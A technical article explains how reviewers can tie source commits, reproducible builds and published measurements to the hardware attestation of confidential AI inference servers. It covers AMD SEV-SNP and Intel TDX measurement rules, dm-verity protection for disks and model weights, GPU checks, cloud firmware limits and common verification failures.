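# Linking source code and build records to the hardware attestation of confidential AI inference servers

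## What hardware attestation proves and what it leaves unproved

Confidential AI inference runs an AI model on a server whose operator cannot read the data passing through it. Processors from AMD and Intel, and newer graphics processors from Nvidia, isolate the memory the model uses, and the hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded. A client can check that statement before sending anything. Providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice advertise this protection, and OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it was testing private inference, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026).

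Suppose a hospital wants a hosted language model to summarise patient records. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) distinguishes three parties to such an arrangement: the data owner (the hospital), the model owner, and the provider of the machines. In this example, the model owner also runs the inference service, on servers rented from a cloud company. Before sending any records, the hospital wants to know that only independently reviewed code will handle them. The signed statement from the hardware provides part of that assurance.

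### What is in an attestation report

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A hash can therefore identify an exact sequence of bytes, but nobody can tell from the hash alone what the file does. The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature for a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not whether the message is true.

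A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software. A program called the hypervisor runs several of them on one physical server and can normally read all their memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory with keys the hypervisor never receives. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. For inference, the protection must also cover the graphics processor. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for confidential inference, pairs an Intel TDX machine with an Nvidia H100 in its confidential mode, so that data travels between the two chips only in encrypted form.

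As the hardware loads a confidential VM's initial contents, it adds each piece to a running hash. The final value is the launch measurement, M. Software inside the VM can then request an attestation report. *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation* (Powell, 2022) describes the report on AMD's chips, which contains M, the chip's firmware version numbers, the policy that restricts things like debugging commands, and 64 bytes of report data that software inside the VM chooses. The chip signs the report with a key derived from a secret unique to that chip, and AMD certifies the key. A valid report therefore proves that a genuine chip, at a known firmware version, started a VM whose initial contents hash to M, and that software in that VM supplied the report data.

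*RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, provides the standard names for the parties. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence, here the confidential VM. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects, and passes the result to a relying party, which acts on it. The relying party here is the hospital's client software, which can also be its own verifier. A reference value provider supplies the expected measurements. Who fills this role matters a great deal for an inference service. The RFC describes the provider as typically a manufacturer.

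### Whom the hospital distrusts

According to Powell, a cloud company could run a malicious hypervisor, attach devices that try to read the VM's memory, misconfigure the platform, or alter the VM's image before launch. AMD assumes the company might do any of these things and relies on it only for availability, since a server's owner can always switch it off. *OpenPcc* also treats the service's own administrators as adversaries and assumes they have privileged access to the entire infrastructure.

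Hosted inference is harder to verify than the case Powell describes because the hospital does not trust the service's staff. In Powell's case, the VM's owner checks the report and already has the expected measurements because the image is their own. Here the service owns the VM, so the hospital receives M but has no expected measurement of its own to compare it with.

Attestation still requires trusting the chip maker, largely because there is no alternative. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) notes that people can publish and review a hardware design, but there appears to be no scalable way to check that a given chip matches it, at least not with the certainty that rebuilding gives for software. Delignat-Lavaud, Fournet and colleagues acknowledge in *Why Should I Trust Your Code?* that an attacker who breaks the hardware, physically or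 through its firmware, could at worst forge a report with any measurement. Everything below assumes that no attacker has done this. It also helps if different companies make the chips and run the service. *OpenPcc* requires this separation and criticizes Apple's Private Cloud Compute for lacking it, because Apple both runs the service and makes the chips that attest to it.

### Two proofs that do not meet

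Three more terms come from software supply-chain security, a field that deals with the origin of programs, largely without considering special hardware. Provenance is a signed record of which source, dependencies and builder produced a file with a given hash. The specification SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a common format for provenance and a set of levels for how well a build resists tampering. A reproducible build produces the same bytes each time it is repeated with the same source and tools, so a stranger can confirm a file's claimed origin by rebuilding it. A transparency log is an append-only public record, and those who check it can detect whether its operator has altered or removed an entry.

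Suppose the service offers the hospital a valid attestation report and valid provenance. The report shows that a machine with launch measurement M is running. The provenance shows that an artifact with digest D, say the disk image of the inference server, came from source commit S. Neither document refers to the other, so the service could publish valid provenance for D and boot something else. Comparing D with M would not reveal this, because the two differ even when the service is honest. D is the hash of a file, while M is a hash over the contents of memory at launch, including firmware that may not be in the file.

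The second gap is between M and the hospital's connection. A report is signed data, and anyone who obtains it can pass it on. Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines*, analyse an attacker who accepts the client's connection at an endpoint the attacker controls, reads the request, relays it to the genuine service and returns the genuine answer. The hospital would therefore still see correct summaries. TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, authenticates a server by its certificate, so the certificate and the attestation report can both be valid but belong to different endpoints.

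### The chain from source to session

*Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026), a paper about programs that attest one another, has a compact way of writing what is needed. Let β be the build, which turns source into an artifact, and μ the procedure that measures an artifact. The expected measurement is then

M = μ(β(S))

and anyone who can compute both functions can derive M from the source and compare it with the value in the report. This works only if the same source always leads to the same measurement. The paper's proof of concept met that condition for a pair of Amazon's Nitro enclaves, each of which displayed the other's reference values.

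In a production service, different people carry out the steps at different times, and someone could swap one thing for another at each handover. The full chain has seven links.

1. Source commit. A commit's identifier is a hash that covers the whole source tree, so reviewers and builders can be sure they mean the same text. It prevents someone from editing the code after the review and passing it off as the reviewed version.

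2. Build. Provenance, an independent rebuild, or a build run inside a confidential VM connects the commit to its output. The substitution to prevent is an artifact made from other sources, or one into which the build machine inserted code. SLSA's list of known attacks has an example of each: the browser extension The Great Suspender, which an attacker published from sources other than the purported ones, and SolarWinds, where attackers planted an implant that added malicious behaviour during every build. The code need not be public for this link to hold. In *Attestable Audit* (2026) the build machine signs the digest of private source code together with the measurement of the result, and the verifier sees neither the code nor the artifact.

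3. Image digest. The hash of the finished image prevents a swap in storage or on the way to the server. In the Codecov attack, somebody used leaked credentials to upload a malicious file to the place from which users downloaded the real one.

4. Predicted launch measurement. Somebody computes, from the image, the firmware and the launch settings, the M that the hardware ought to report. Without this value the host could boot a different image, or the right image on top of altered firmware, and still point to the good digest.

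5. Published entry. The service records the expected M in a transparency log, together with D and S. The danger here is a special build for one victim. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues imagine a provider, perhaps under pressure from a local authority, who directs one user's requests to a variant that silently forwards them to a third party, with a valid signature and the label of a security update. A log does not stop the provider from registering such a variant. It prevents the provider from doing so in secret, and auditors can find the entry later and show who signed it.

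6. Attestation report. The hardware's signature over M prevents an ordinary server, or a confidential VM with other software in it, from standing in for the published one.

7. Session key. The software in the VM generates a key pair and puts the hash of the public key in the report data. If the client makes sure that its connection depends on that key, an attacker can no longer put an endpoint of their own in the middle, so long as the private key stays inside the VM.

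Reviewers, builders and auditors can establish the links up to the published entry days in advance, so little of the work falls to the hospital while a doctor waits for a summary. When the client connects, it has to check the log's proof for that entry, the signature on the report, the key, and whether the two values of M match.

### Why provenance for the application is not enough

Provenance for an inference server covers only the server program. *Where SLSA fits*, a chapter of a practical guide to confidential containers, lists the layers beneath it that remain uncovered: the kernel and the first programs it starts, the virtual firmware, the paravisor (a layer of software that some clouds run between the hypervisor and the guest's own kernel) and the processor's own module. Some of these layers have complete power over the application. A kernel, for example, can read the memory of every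 program it runs, so the hospital could verify perfect provenance for the server program while an altered kernel copied out each record.

A builder can also produce provenance for a kernel or for firmware. But each record is separate, and SLSA states that an artifact's level is independent of its dependencies' levels. The service also often does not control the firmware. In *Transparency has value* (2025), the engineer who writes as deeglaze reported that all public cloud companies put their own virtual firmware into confidential VMs, and that a customer's VM could at any time reboot into a different version that was validly signed but never announced.

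*Where SLSA fits* recommends joining the two kinds of evidence by placing a hash of the provenance document in the report data, and calls the result a strong guarantee that does not require reproducible firmware. This seems to overstate the guarantee. Software inside the VM writes that field, and according to Powell, AMD's firmware does not interpret it. A doctored kernel could insert the hash of a genuine provenance document for a program that is not running. The field is good evidence only if the verifier knows from M that the software writing it computes the hash from what it actually loaded. To know that, the verifier must be able to trace M to code that people have reviewed.

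### Who supplies the expected measurement

Attestation on its own fails differently, because the hospital compares M with a reference value that somebody has to supply. In a 2024 talk at the developer conference FOSDEM, *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, Malte Poll and Paul Meyer said that any software vendor whose reference values the client accepts can mount an attack by supplying the value for a malicious binary. The comparison then succeeds, but the client has learned only that the vendor's chosen software is running. They add that building everything oneself does not help anyone else, because the others must still trust whoever did the building.

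Their subtitle overstates the case by calling remote attestation "worthless" without reproducible builds. Even an unexplained M stops the cloud company from tampering with the image that the service released, which may be enough for a customer who trusts the service and worries only about the cloud. It isn't enough for the hospital, whose threat model includes the service's staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that if the data owner cannot audit the workload, the processing may still be confidential, but the data owner must explicitly trust the model owner.

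Publishing the source code does not fix this by itself. *They don't care about this* (Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues, 2026) examines Secret Network, a blockchain platform that promises private contracts and runs them in Intel SGX enclaves, an older technology that protects one process rather than a whole VM. The source is public, but the developers sign the production enclave with a key they do not disclose, and the researchers got a different measurement when they built the code themselves. Users therefore have only the developers' word that the published code is what is running. The researchers were able to reproduce the measurement of a newer version for AMD's SEV-SNP from the public instructions.

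Secret Network is fairly typical. Of the 115 projects Wilde and colleagues studied, 105 were not reproducible, and 88 lacked either public source or a reference measurement to compare a rebuild with. Most of those projects use SGX. Four of the fifteen SEV-SNP projects were reproducible. Fifteen is too few to say much about confidential VMs in general, but the result gives little reason to think the problem has gone away.

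In principle, the hospital could download all the source, dependencies and build tools, review them, rebuild the image and match the result against M. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues think this expects too much, because critical flaws survive years of expert review and cloud services often change weekly, sometimes in a hurry to close a security hole. They would accept a permanent public record instead, so that anyone who suspects a breach of trust can audit the code afterwards and find out who endorsed it. Wilde and colleagues put more weight on rebuilding, but they do not expect every user to do it, because a few skilled people can review the source, derive the measurement and publish it for the rest. Under both proposals, the hospital does not have to compile anything, but it needs a reference value that someone other than the service can trace to source, and that person must be able to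 work out M without access to the service's machines.

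## Predicting the launch measurement of an inference server

To compute M without access to the service's machines, a reviewer needs the processor's rule for computing it, the files the service loads, and the settings it uses to start the VM. AMD and Intel publish their rules, and a service that wants outsiders to check it can publish the rest. The hospital's inference server consists of virtual firmware, a kernel, an initial filesystem, a disk with the server program, a configuration file, and perhaps a hundred gigabytes of model weights. AMD's hardware directly hashes only the firmware. Any other component can enter M only through a hash stored in something M already covers. Such a hash helps only if a measured program compares it with the actual file and stops when they differ.

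### AMD's launch digest, page by page

Before a SEV-SNP machine runs its first instruction, the hypervisor hands over its initial memory in pages of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes) to AMD's secure processor, a small separate processor on the same chip. The secure processor encrypts the pages and adds each one to a running hash, L. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) gives the rule. L starts as 48 zero bytes, and every page replaces it:

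L_new = SHA-384(PAGE_INFO)

SHA-384 is a hash function with a 48-byte result, and PAGE_INFO is a record of 112 bytes:

| Field | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Current digest | 48 | L as the previous page left it |
| Contents | 48 | SHA-384 of the page's 4,096 bytes, or zeros for some page types |
| Length | 2 | The number 112 |
| Page type | 1 | For example normal, zero or processor state |
| Migration flag | 1 | Whether the page belongs to an image used for migrating VMs |
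| Permissions | 4 | What less privileged software in the VM may do with the page |
| Address | 8 | Where the page sits in the VM's memory |

The launch measurement M is the value of the running digest L after the last page. Each record starts with the digest of all earlier pages, so M depends on the order of the pages as well as their contents. Loading the same page at a different address also changes M. The hypervisor may supply memory in 2 MiB pages, but the secure processor then computes L as if it had received 512 pages of 4 KiB, so the reviewer can predict M without knowing which page size the hypervisor used.

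For normal pages, the record contains a hash of the page's bytes. For four other types, it contains only the type and address, with zeros in place of a content hash: pages that start out empty, a page into which the secure processor writes keys for the VM, a page listing the processor's features, and pages that AMD calls unmeasured. M therefore shows that an unmeasured page exists and where it is, but the hypervisor can fill it with anything, so software in the VM must treat its contents as untrusted. The hypervisor also writes the list of processor features. The secure processor rejects insecure values in the standard and extended ranges of that list but does not check entries outside them.

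A virtual processor also needs starting values for its registers, including the address of its first instruction. These values are stored in a page called the VMSA, which the secure processor hashes like a normal page, except that it treats two clock-scaling fields as zero. If the VMSA were not hashed, the host could load the reviewed memory unchanged but start a processor at a different instruction in it. KVM, the hypervisor in the Linux kernel, submits one VMSA for each virtual processor as it finishes the launch. The VMSAs have no ordinary place in the VM's memory, so Docs.rs' *sev 7.1.0*, an open library that repeats AMD's computation, gives them all the same fixed address.

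M does not cover everything the host decides at launch. The launch policy is a separate field of the attestation report, so a VM that permits debugging can have the same M as one that forbids it. Debugging lets the host request decrypted memory from the secure processor, so a verifier that compares M and ignores the policy could accept a VM whose memory the host can read. The host can also supply 32 bytes called host data, which the secure processor copies into the report without interpreting them. The verifier needs to compare these separately too.

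AMD offers one more check at the end of the launch. The party starting the VM can attach a signed block containing the expected M and policy, and the secure processor will not run the VM if either differs. The attestation report then includes a hash of the signer's key. A client that accepted this key instead of a list of measurements would not need an update with each release, but it would also accept anything the service signed, so this option does not help the hospital.

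### How the kernel and its command line get in

The usual open-source virtual firmware is OVMF. If it starts a bootloader from disk, as an ordinary PC does, M covers the firmware and nothing after it. *Full Trust Alchemist* (Galanou, Lubitz and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the normal coverage of a basic SEV-SNP report. Two VMs with the same firmware but different kernels would then have the same M.

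Measured direct boot extends M to cover the kernel, the initial filesystem (often called the initrd, a small archive of programs that the kernel unpacks into memory and runs first), and the kernel command line (a line of settings that the kernel reads as it starts). The hypervisor hashes each of them with SHA-256 and writes the three 32-byte hashes into a page that it submits as a normal page. OVMF then receives the files from the host, hashes them itself, and starts the kernel only if all three hashes match those in the page.

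The layout of that page has to be exact. In the code of Docs.rs' *sev 8.0.0*, a later release of the same library, the table has an 18-byte header and three 50-byte entries for the command line, initial filesystem and kernel, in that order. The rest of the page is zeros. The library appends a zero byte to the command line before hashing it, so hashing only the visible text gives the wrong value. According to a comment in the code, the table must be identical to the one that QEMU, the program that sets up the virtual machine and its devices, produces.

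The hash page protects the files only if the firmware compares them with it. Otherwise, the host can supply another kernel while M stays the same. The manual page for Arch Linux's *virt-qemu-sev-validate*, a checking tool for older generations of SEV, also requires a firmware build that cannot load stored variables from NVRAM, the memory in which a PC keeps its boot settings. The host could edit those settings without changing any measured page, so the same condition makes sense for SEV-SNP.

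Some services combine the kernel, initial RAM disk and command line in one file, a unified kernel image. Onidel, a hosting company, recommends this to its customers because any change to the command line or initial RAM disk then changes the file that is measured. Mistakes are less likely because there is no separate command line to forget, but the host's hypervisor and the firmware still have to measure and check the file.

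### Counting the pages of a 2 MiB firmware

Suppose the service uses a 2 MiB (2,097,152-byte) OVMF file. At 4,096 bytes per page, the file fills 512 pages, and each page updates L once. The firmware ends at the 4 GiB mark in the VM's memory, so the first record has the hexadecimal address FFE00000, the next FFE01000, and the last FFFFF000.

The firmware file also contains a list of further regions that the hypervisor must add. The copy in the source tree of QEMU includes stretches of working memory, the page for secrets and the page for processor features. Call the number of working-memory pages z, which depends on the firmware build. They start empty, so they count as zero pages. With the hash page for the kernel files and four virtual processors, the launch takes

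512 + z + 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 = 519 + z

updates, and M is the result of the last one.

Adding a fifth processor to the same VM produces an M with no visible resemblance to the old one, although no code has changed. VirTEE's *sev-snp-measure*, an open tool that computes M offline, processes the firmware first, then the kernel hashes, then the processor states. The fifth processor therefore adds one more record, which contains the old M as its current digest, and the new M is the hash of that record.

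Changing a single character of the command line also changes M. VirTEE's example uses the line "console=ttyS0 loglevel=7". Replacing the 7 with an 8, which only makes the kernel print more messages, changes the SHA-256 hash in the table. This changes the content hash of the page that holds the table, then L at that page and every later value of L, up to M. The number of updates stays at 519 + z, and nothing before the hash page changes.

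Some less obvious settings also change M. Under QEMU, according to VirTEE, the starting state of each processor includes a number identifying the processor model, so a VM configured as a different model has a different M. The starting state also includes a set of feature flags, whose default value was 0x1 until version 6.6 of the Linux kernel and 0x21 afterwards, because the newer kernel enables an additional feature. Upgrading the host can therefore change M for every VM on it, even if the image is unchanged.

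A service that runs one release on three machine sizes, two processor models and two generations of host kernel would need 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 reference values. Having twelve values is harmless as long as reviewers can derive all of them from the same files. If reviewers cannot derive one, the client accepts a machine that nobody outside the service has reviewed.

### Tools that compute the value offline

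VirTEE's tool takes the firmware, kernel, initial filesystem and command line, together with the number and model of the virtual processors, and prints the expected M. It needs no AMD hardware. It can also write the measured processor states to files, which helps diagnose a mismatch because a reviewer cannot tell from M alone which input was wrong. A reviewer can calculate the digest for the firmware only and give it to someone else, who continues from there. That person still needs a compatible firmware file, and must either trust the reviewer's digest or recompute it.

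The project lists several alternatives: a Go port, the Rust library described above with its command-line companion snpguest, snp-digest-rs, go-sev-guest, and AMD's utilities. A reviewer who gets a surprising value can at least compare results from several independent programs to see whether a bug in one of them caused it.

Some of the listed tools, including those of the virtualisation library libvirt, are for the older SEV and SEV-ES, which compute the measurement differently. QEMU's documentation describes this older measurement as a keyed hash over the interface version, the policy, a random number and a digest of the loaded data. It therefore covers the policy, unlike M on SEV-SNP, and changes at every launch. A value computed this way will never match a SEV-SNP report.

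### Intel's five registers

Intel splits the same job among five registers. The processor's side fills one before the VM runs, and software in the VM fills the other four afterwards. Intel's TDX specification (2025) calls the first one MRTD, the build-time measurement register, where "build" means assembling the VM in memory, not compiling its software.

The TDX module, a layer of Intel software that the processor protects from the hypervisor, computes MRTD as one SHA-384 hash over the assembly process. When the hypervisor adds a page, the module hashes the page's address. A separate operation hashes the page's data in 256-byte chunks, each with its address. A final operation closes the register, after which no more measured pages can be added. Our 2 MiB firmware needs 512 page additions and, if the hypervisor has all the firmware's data measured, 8,192 data operations.

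The hypervisor may leave a page's data out of the measurement if the VM's code will wipe the page anyway, so that only the page's address is measured. Leaving out the data of a firmware page would change MRTD, so the host gains nothing by doing it. The module does not measure its control pages, including those for each virtual processor. Adding a virtual processor therefore does not change MRTD, although the firmware may still record the machine's configuration in one of the other registers.

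The four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, start at zero. Software in the VM can change register i only by extending it with a value x:

RTMR[i] = SHA384(RTMR[i] || x)

where || means that the two values stand one after the other. If the firmware extends a register with the kernel's hash k and then with the command line's hash c, the register contains SHA384(SHA384(0 || k) || c). Swapping k and c gives another result. No instruction sets a register back, so a program that takes over the VM later can add entries but cannot remove the trace of what ran before. A patch on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025) compares the four registers to those of a TPM, a security chip in many PCs that records how the machine booted.

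Firmware written by an attacker can extend a runtime register with the hash of the reviewed kernel and then start a different kernel. A verifier therefore has to establish from MRTD that the firmware is trustworthy before relying on the runtime registers, and then establish that the kernel is trustworthy before relying on what it recorded. Intel suggests that firmware use the registers the way a TPM is used during secure boot, but lets software decide which layer extends which register. To predict the register values, a reviewer therefore needs to know the firmware's conventions and every value it records, in order. Reviewers normally take these values from a log that the VM supplies with its evidence. The log needs no signature, because replaying a false log would not produce the signed register value.

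MRTD and the four registers together serve the same purpose as AMD's single M, so M refers to both below. Like AMD, Intel keeps the setting that permits debugging in a separate field, which the verifier also has to check.

### From the command line to the disk

The server program is stored on a disk that the host provides and can rewrite at any time. Linux's dm-verity protects the disk with one hash. A tool divides the disk into 4 KiB blocks and hashes each block, packs the hashes into new blocks, hashes those, and continues until a single hash remains, the root hash r. When a program reads a block, the kernel checks the block against its hash, and that hash against the levels above, up to r. If the host has altered the block or any of these hashes, the read fails.

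The service puts r on the kernel command line. M then covers r, and r covers every byte of the disk. A reviewer who has the image can now get from its digest to the number in the attestation report:

1. Hash the disk image and compare the result with the digest D in the provenance.
2. Run the dm-verity tool on the same image to get r. D and r are different hashes of the same disk, and D alone does not yield r.
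3. Insert r in the published command line.
4. Hash the kernel, the initial filesystem and the command line, and build the page with the three hashes.
5. Give the firmware, that page and the processor settings to the calculator, and read off M.

On Intel, the last two steps produce MRTD and the runtime registers instead. The dm-verity tool mixes a salt into every hash, so a reviewer who uses a different salt gets a different root hash r from an identical disk. The tool picks the salt at random by default, so the service has to publish the salt or fix it in advance.

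On the command line, r is only text, so the programs in the initial filesystem have to read it, use it to set up dm-verity, and stop if that fails. If they fall back to an unprotected disk so that the VM can still start, M is still correct but proves nothing about the server program. The reviewer therefore has to read the initial filesystem's code as well as hash it, which is easier because the code is small.

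The same method works for a configuration file. The service adds the file's hash to the command line, as the confidential inference provider Tinfoil does. A program that runs early in the VM then hashes the file and stops if the two hashes differ. The file can also list the digests of the service's container images, which a measured program checks before it starts the containers. Containers pulled after boot on another party's instructions need additional mechanisms. This approach keeps the command line short, but each new commitment depends on one more piece of code to do the comparison.

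### Model weights

The weights are too large to measure at launch. A model with 70 billion parameters of two bytes each takes 140 GB, or about 34 million pages, and AMD's secure processor would have to encrypt and hash every page before the VM ran its first instruction. Tinfoil instead packages the weights as a read-only dm-verity volume and writes the root hash in its configuration file. At boot, the VM rejects a volume with a different root hash.

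A hash tree for 140 GB of data takes only about 1.1 GB. Each 4 KiB block holds 128 hashes of 32 bytes, so the 34 million data blocks need about 267,000 blocks of hashes. The levels above that need 2,087 blocks, then 17, then 1. The kernel checks blocks as the server reads them.

Checking the weight file's hash once at boot and then loading the file would be simpler but unsafe, because the host controls the disk. The host could return the right bytes for the first read and different bytes for the second, after the check has passed. The service can avoid this by copying the weights into protected memory and hashing that copy, which uses more memory, or by checking each read as dm-verity does.

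A root hash identifies weights without revealing them. If the model owner keeps the weights private, the hospital can use the hash to check that the service uses the same weights as yesterday, or the ones a trusted evaluator tested, but it can't learn from the hash what the model will do.

### Tying the graphics processor to the CPU's report

Neither AMD's page records nor Intel's registers include the GPU. An Nvidia GPU in confidential mode signs its own evidence and has its own certificates. The host decides which GPU to attach to each VM, so it could attach one with its protection switched off without changing M.

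Tinfoil's boot code links the two. After the kernel has started, a program in the VM runs Nvidia's checking tool, nvattest, on each GPU and aborts the boot if any GPU fails. The hospital never sees the GPUs' evidence, but it can infer from M that they passed, because M identifies the boot code, that code lets the server start only after every GPU has passed, and a server with this M is answering.

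The inference is only as reliable as the boot code. A reviewer has to read that code to find out which GPU firmware versions it accepts, whether a failed or missing check really stops the boot, and where it gets the values it compares against. The inference also applies only to the time of boot. On a server that runs for weeks, a GPU may reset after boot, and whether it is checked again depends on the software in the VM.

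Alternatively, the VM can send the GPU's evidence to the client and put a hash of that evidence in the report data, next to the hash of the session key. The client can then apply its own rules, such as refusing a firmware version with a known flaw. As with anything in the report data, the client still depends on M, because a modified VM could present genuine evidence from a properly configured GPU in another machine.

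### What changes on a public cloud

Unlike in the cases so far, a service on most public clouds cannot choose its own firmware and hypervisor settings, because the provider puts its own firmware into every VM. deeglaze's *Move fast, make shit* names one exception, customers who rent a whole physical server. Most providers do not publish reproducible builds of their firmware, according to *Where SLSA fits*, but Amazon's cloud, AWS, does. Its build is based on a 2022 release of the underlying code, which deeglaze considers poorly maintained. VirTEE's tool has a setting for Amazon's hypervisor, so outsiders can account for at least the firmware in an AWS launch measurement.

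Without one, the reviewer can still record M and notice when it changes, but cannot compute it. The provider has to state which value is correct, which makes it the reference value provider for its own firmware. Users who adopted confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider then have to trust it for this value.

According to deeglaze, an engineer who works on the matter at Google, Microsoft's Azure once let selected customers bring their own firmware but stopped because too few wanted to maintain it. He guesses that supporting it properly would cost at least 20 million dollars, plus at least a million a year. This suggests that if the hospital's service wants an M that outsiders can predict, it should rent whole servers rather than wait for cloud providers to support customers' own firmware.

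Where a cloud runs a paravisor, the launch measurement covers the first layers of the boot, starting with the paravisor. A virtual TPM, which is software that imitates a TPM chip, then records the rest of the boot, including the kernel, in registers that it extends with the same kind of formula as Intel's. It signs the register values with its own key. The client therefore has one signed statement from the hardware about the first layers and another from the virtual TPM about the kernel and whatever follows, and it needs a reason to believe the second.

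If the virtual TPM runs inside the confidential VM, for example in the paravisor, the hardware can give a client reason to trust the TPM's records. The measured layer that runs the TPM puts the hash of the TPM's key in the report data, so a client that knows the layer is trustworthy can trust the records too. Coconut-SVSM, an open-source privileged layer of this kind for AMD's chips, would let a reviewer compute M with the layer included. VirTEE's tool has a mode for it that takes two extra inputs: the layer's program file and either the size or the contents of the firmware's variable store.

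If the virtual TPM runs on the host, the customer has to trust the host. According to deeglaze, Google's attestation service for VMs on the older SEV works this way. The host provides a TPM that measures the boot components and signs the measurements with a key issued by Google. Google's Confidential Space uses this service to issue a token attesting that a container with a given digest is running. The token is convenient because a reviewer knows that digest from the build, but the claim comes from Google and no chip maker has signed it.

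Where the first unexplained measurement occurs therefore determines which layers the client must take on the provider's word. If the server uses unpublished firmware and a paravisor with an internal TPM, the client has to trust the provider for both layers, and its confidence in the kernel, command line, disk and weights depends on them. If the TPM is on the host, the client has to trust the provider for the entire boot record.

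A cloud's attestation service does not necessarily check the launch measurement. In 2025 deeglaze found that Intel's service confirmed that a TDX report was genuine but did not check MRTD (the launch measurement) or the runtime registers, and that Microsoft's passed the measurement values on for the customer to compare. A client that accepts the service's "valid" result without comparing the measurements itself verifies the hardware but would accept any software running on it.

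### Failures and how each one shows

Several ordinary mistakes break the connection between M and the reviewed files, and two of them do so even though the comparison of M correctly succeeds.

| Failure | What an attacker can do | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured command line | Remove the disk's root hash, or have the kernel start another program first | M stays the same when one character changes |
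| Host-chosen firmware | Load firmware that skips the comparison of kernel hashes | M matches no value computed from published files, or changes after a reboot without a new release |
| Writable disk | Replace the server program after the review | M gives no sign; the VM boots from an altered disk |
| Weights loaded without a check | Serve an altered or cheaper model | M gives no sign; the server starts with a swapped weight file |

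A single setting can leave the command line unmeasured. In Murik's OVMF patch, *OvmfPkg/ResetVector*, the hypervisor fills the page with the hashes or, if kernel hashing is off, adds it as a page of zeros. The VM boots normally either way. With hashing off, the client sees a mismatch at once if the service computed its reference value using the kernel files. But if the service copied the value from a machine already running with hashing off, the value keeps matching whatever kernel the host supplies. This is a strong reason to derive reference values from files and never from the server.

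Changing the disk or the weights does not change M, so they need a different kind of test. The builder can change one byte of the disk and try to boot, then do the same with the weights and the configuration file. The VM should refuse to boot or fail when it reads the altered block. For the firmware and the command line, a changed byte should give a different M. An outside reviewer without a test machine can look for the root hashes in the command line and the configuration, and then for the code that stops on a mismatch.

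Tinfoil's VMs normally keep temporary files in memory and lose them at each boot, but a customer can opt for an encrypted volume that persists. Tinfoil states that this volume is not measured and that the host could replace it with an older copy. This is acceptable for stored data but would not be for programs, because the host could restore a version with a known flaw.

Even a disk that passes every test does not include changes made later. Galanou and colleagues list the usual sources of these changes: tools that configure a VM after it boots, services that apply security settings during startup, and administrators who change a running deployment. If the inference image contains a remote login for the service's staff, they can read the hospital's records even though M correctly identifies the image.

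## Building the image so that anyone can rebuild it

A reviewer calculates M from finished files: the firmware, the kernel, the initial filesystem and the disk. If they download these from the service and get a matching M, they know that the server runs those files, but not that the files came from the published source. To check that, they have to build the files from the commit themselves and calculate M from the result.

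Secret Network's *Full Verification* gives the steps for one type of confidential VM. The reviewer fetches the attestation report from the running machine and notes the measurement. They then clone the build repository and build the firmware, the kernel, the initial filesystem and an archive containing the root filesystem. The reviewer calculates the expected measurement with VirTEE's tool for AMD or the reproduce-mr tool for Intel, and compares it with the measurement from the machine. The instructions also offer the four files as a download, but a reviewer who downloads them has to trust whoever built them.

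The reviewer also needs to know how the service ran its build. For each release of CCF, a framework for confidential applications, Microsoft's *Reproducible Build* page links to a file that lists the commit, the container image in which the build ran, and the date of the package snapshot it used. A script uses the file to repeat the build, and the reviewer compares its output with the original byte by byte. This reproduces a software package, not a whole machine image, but an inference service could publish the same information for every file that M covers.

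When the two values of M differ, the values alone don't show whether an attacker or a difference in build time was the cause. A mismatch is therefore informative only if honest builds always produce the same value.

### Why two builds of the same source differ

Most builds take in more than their source code. One extra input is the time, which compilers, archives and filesystems often record. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, rebuilt 709,816 packages from the Nix package manager's collection and compared them with the originals. Of the 86,317 differing packages they could analyse, 14.8% contained a build date. The usual fix is to set the variable SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH to a fixed time, which build tools use instead of the clock, but this works only for tools that support the variable.

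The researchers also searched for environment variables, random build identifiers, and details of the build machine such as its kernel version. Together with dates, these explained only 19.7% of the differing packages, so a service that removes the well-known causes may still have many differences to trace.

Compilers often record the directory that holds the source code, so two people who build the same code in different directories can get different programs. GCC, a common C compiler, can replace the real directory with a fixed name through its `-ffile-prefix-map` option. Alternatively, the service can publish the path of its build directory so that everyone can use the same one.

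Filesystems list the contents of a directory in different orders, so a tool that packs files in the order it receives them produces different archives. Sorting the list first fixes this. The filesystem also affected Wilde and colleagues' build of Mystikos, a system for running Linux programs in SGX enclaves. The program's hash changed when they moved the build from ext4 to XFS.

Disk images have additional problems because dm-verity hashes every block, including timestamps and identifiers that no program in the VM reads. According to Reproducible Builds' *System images*, creating an empty ext4 filesystem, mounting it and then modifying it will not produce the same result twice. The builder should instead write the whole filesystem in one step from a sorted archive, with a fixed identifier and a fixed seed for its internal hashing. Many packages' installation scripts also introduce differences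 by generating caches or updating the password file. The project suggests correcting the scripts or postponing their work until the first boot. On a read-only disk, the VM would have to keep the postponed results in memory, so correcting the scripts seems better here.

Dependencies change when a build installs "the latest" version of something. A worked example in AWS's *Establishing verifiable security* pins the Ubuntu base image by its hash and five packages by version number. This is much better than pinning nothing, but one of the packages, build-essential, installs a compiler without fixing its exact version, so a later rebuild could use a newer one. Version numbers are also weaker than hashes because the builder still trusts the archive to supply the same file under the same number, as Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* points out about an early build of Signal's contact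 discovery service. A dated snapshot of the whole package archive, with a hash for each file, solves both problems.

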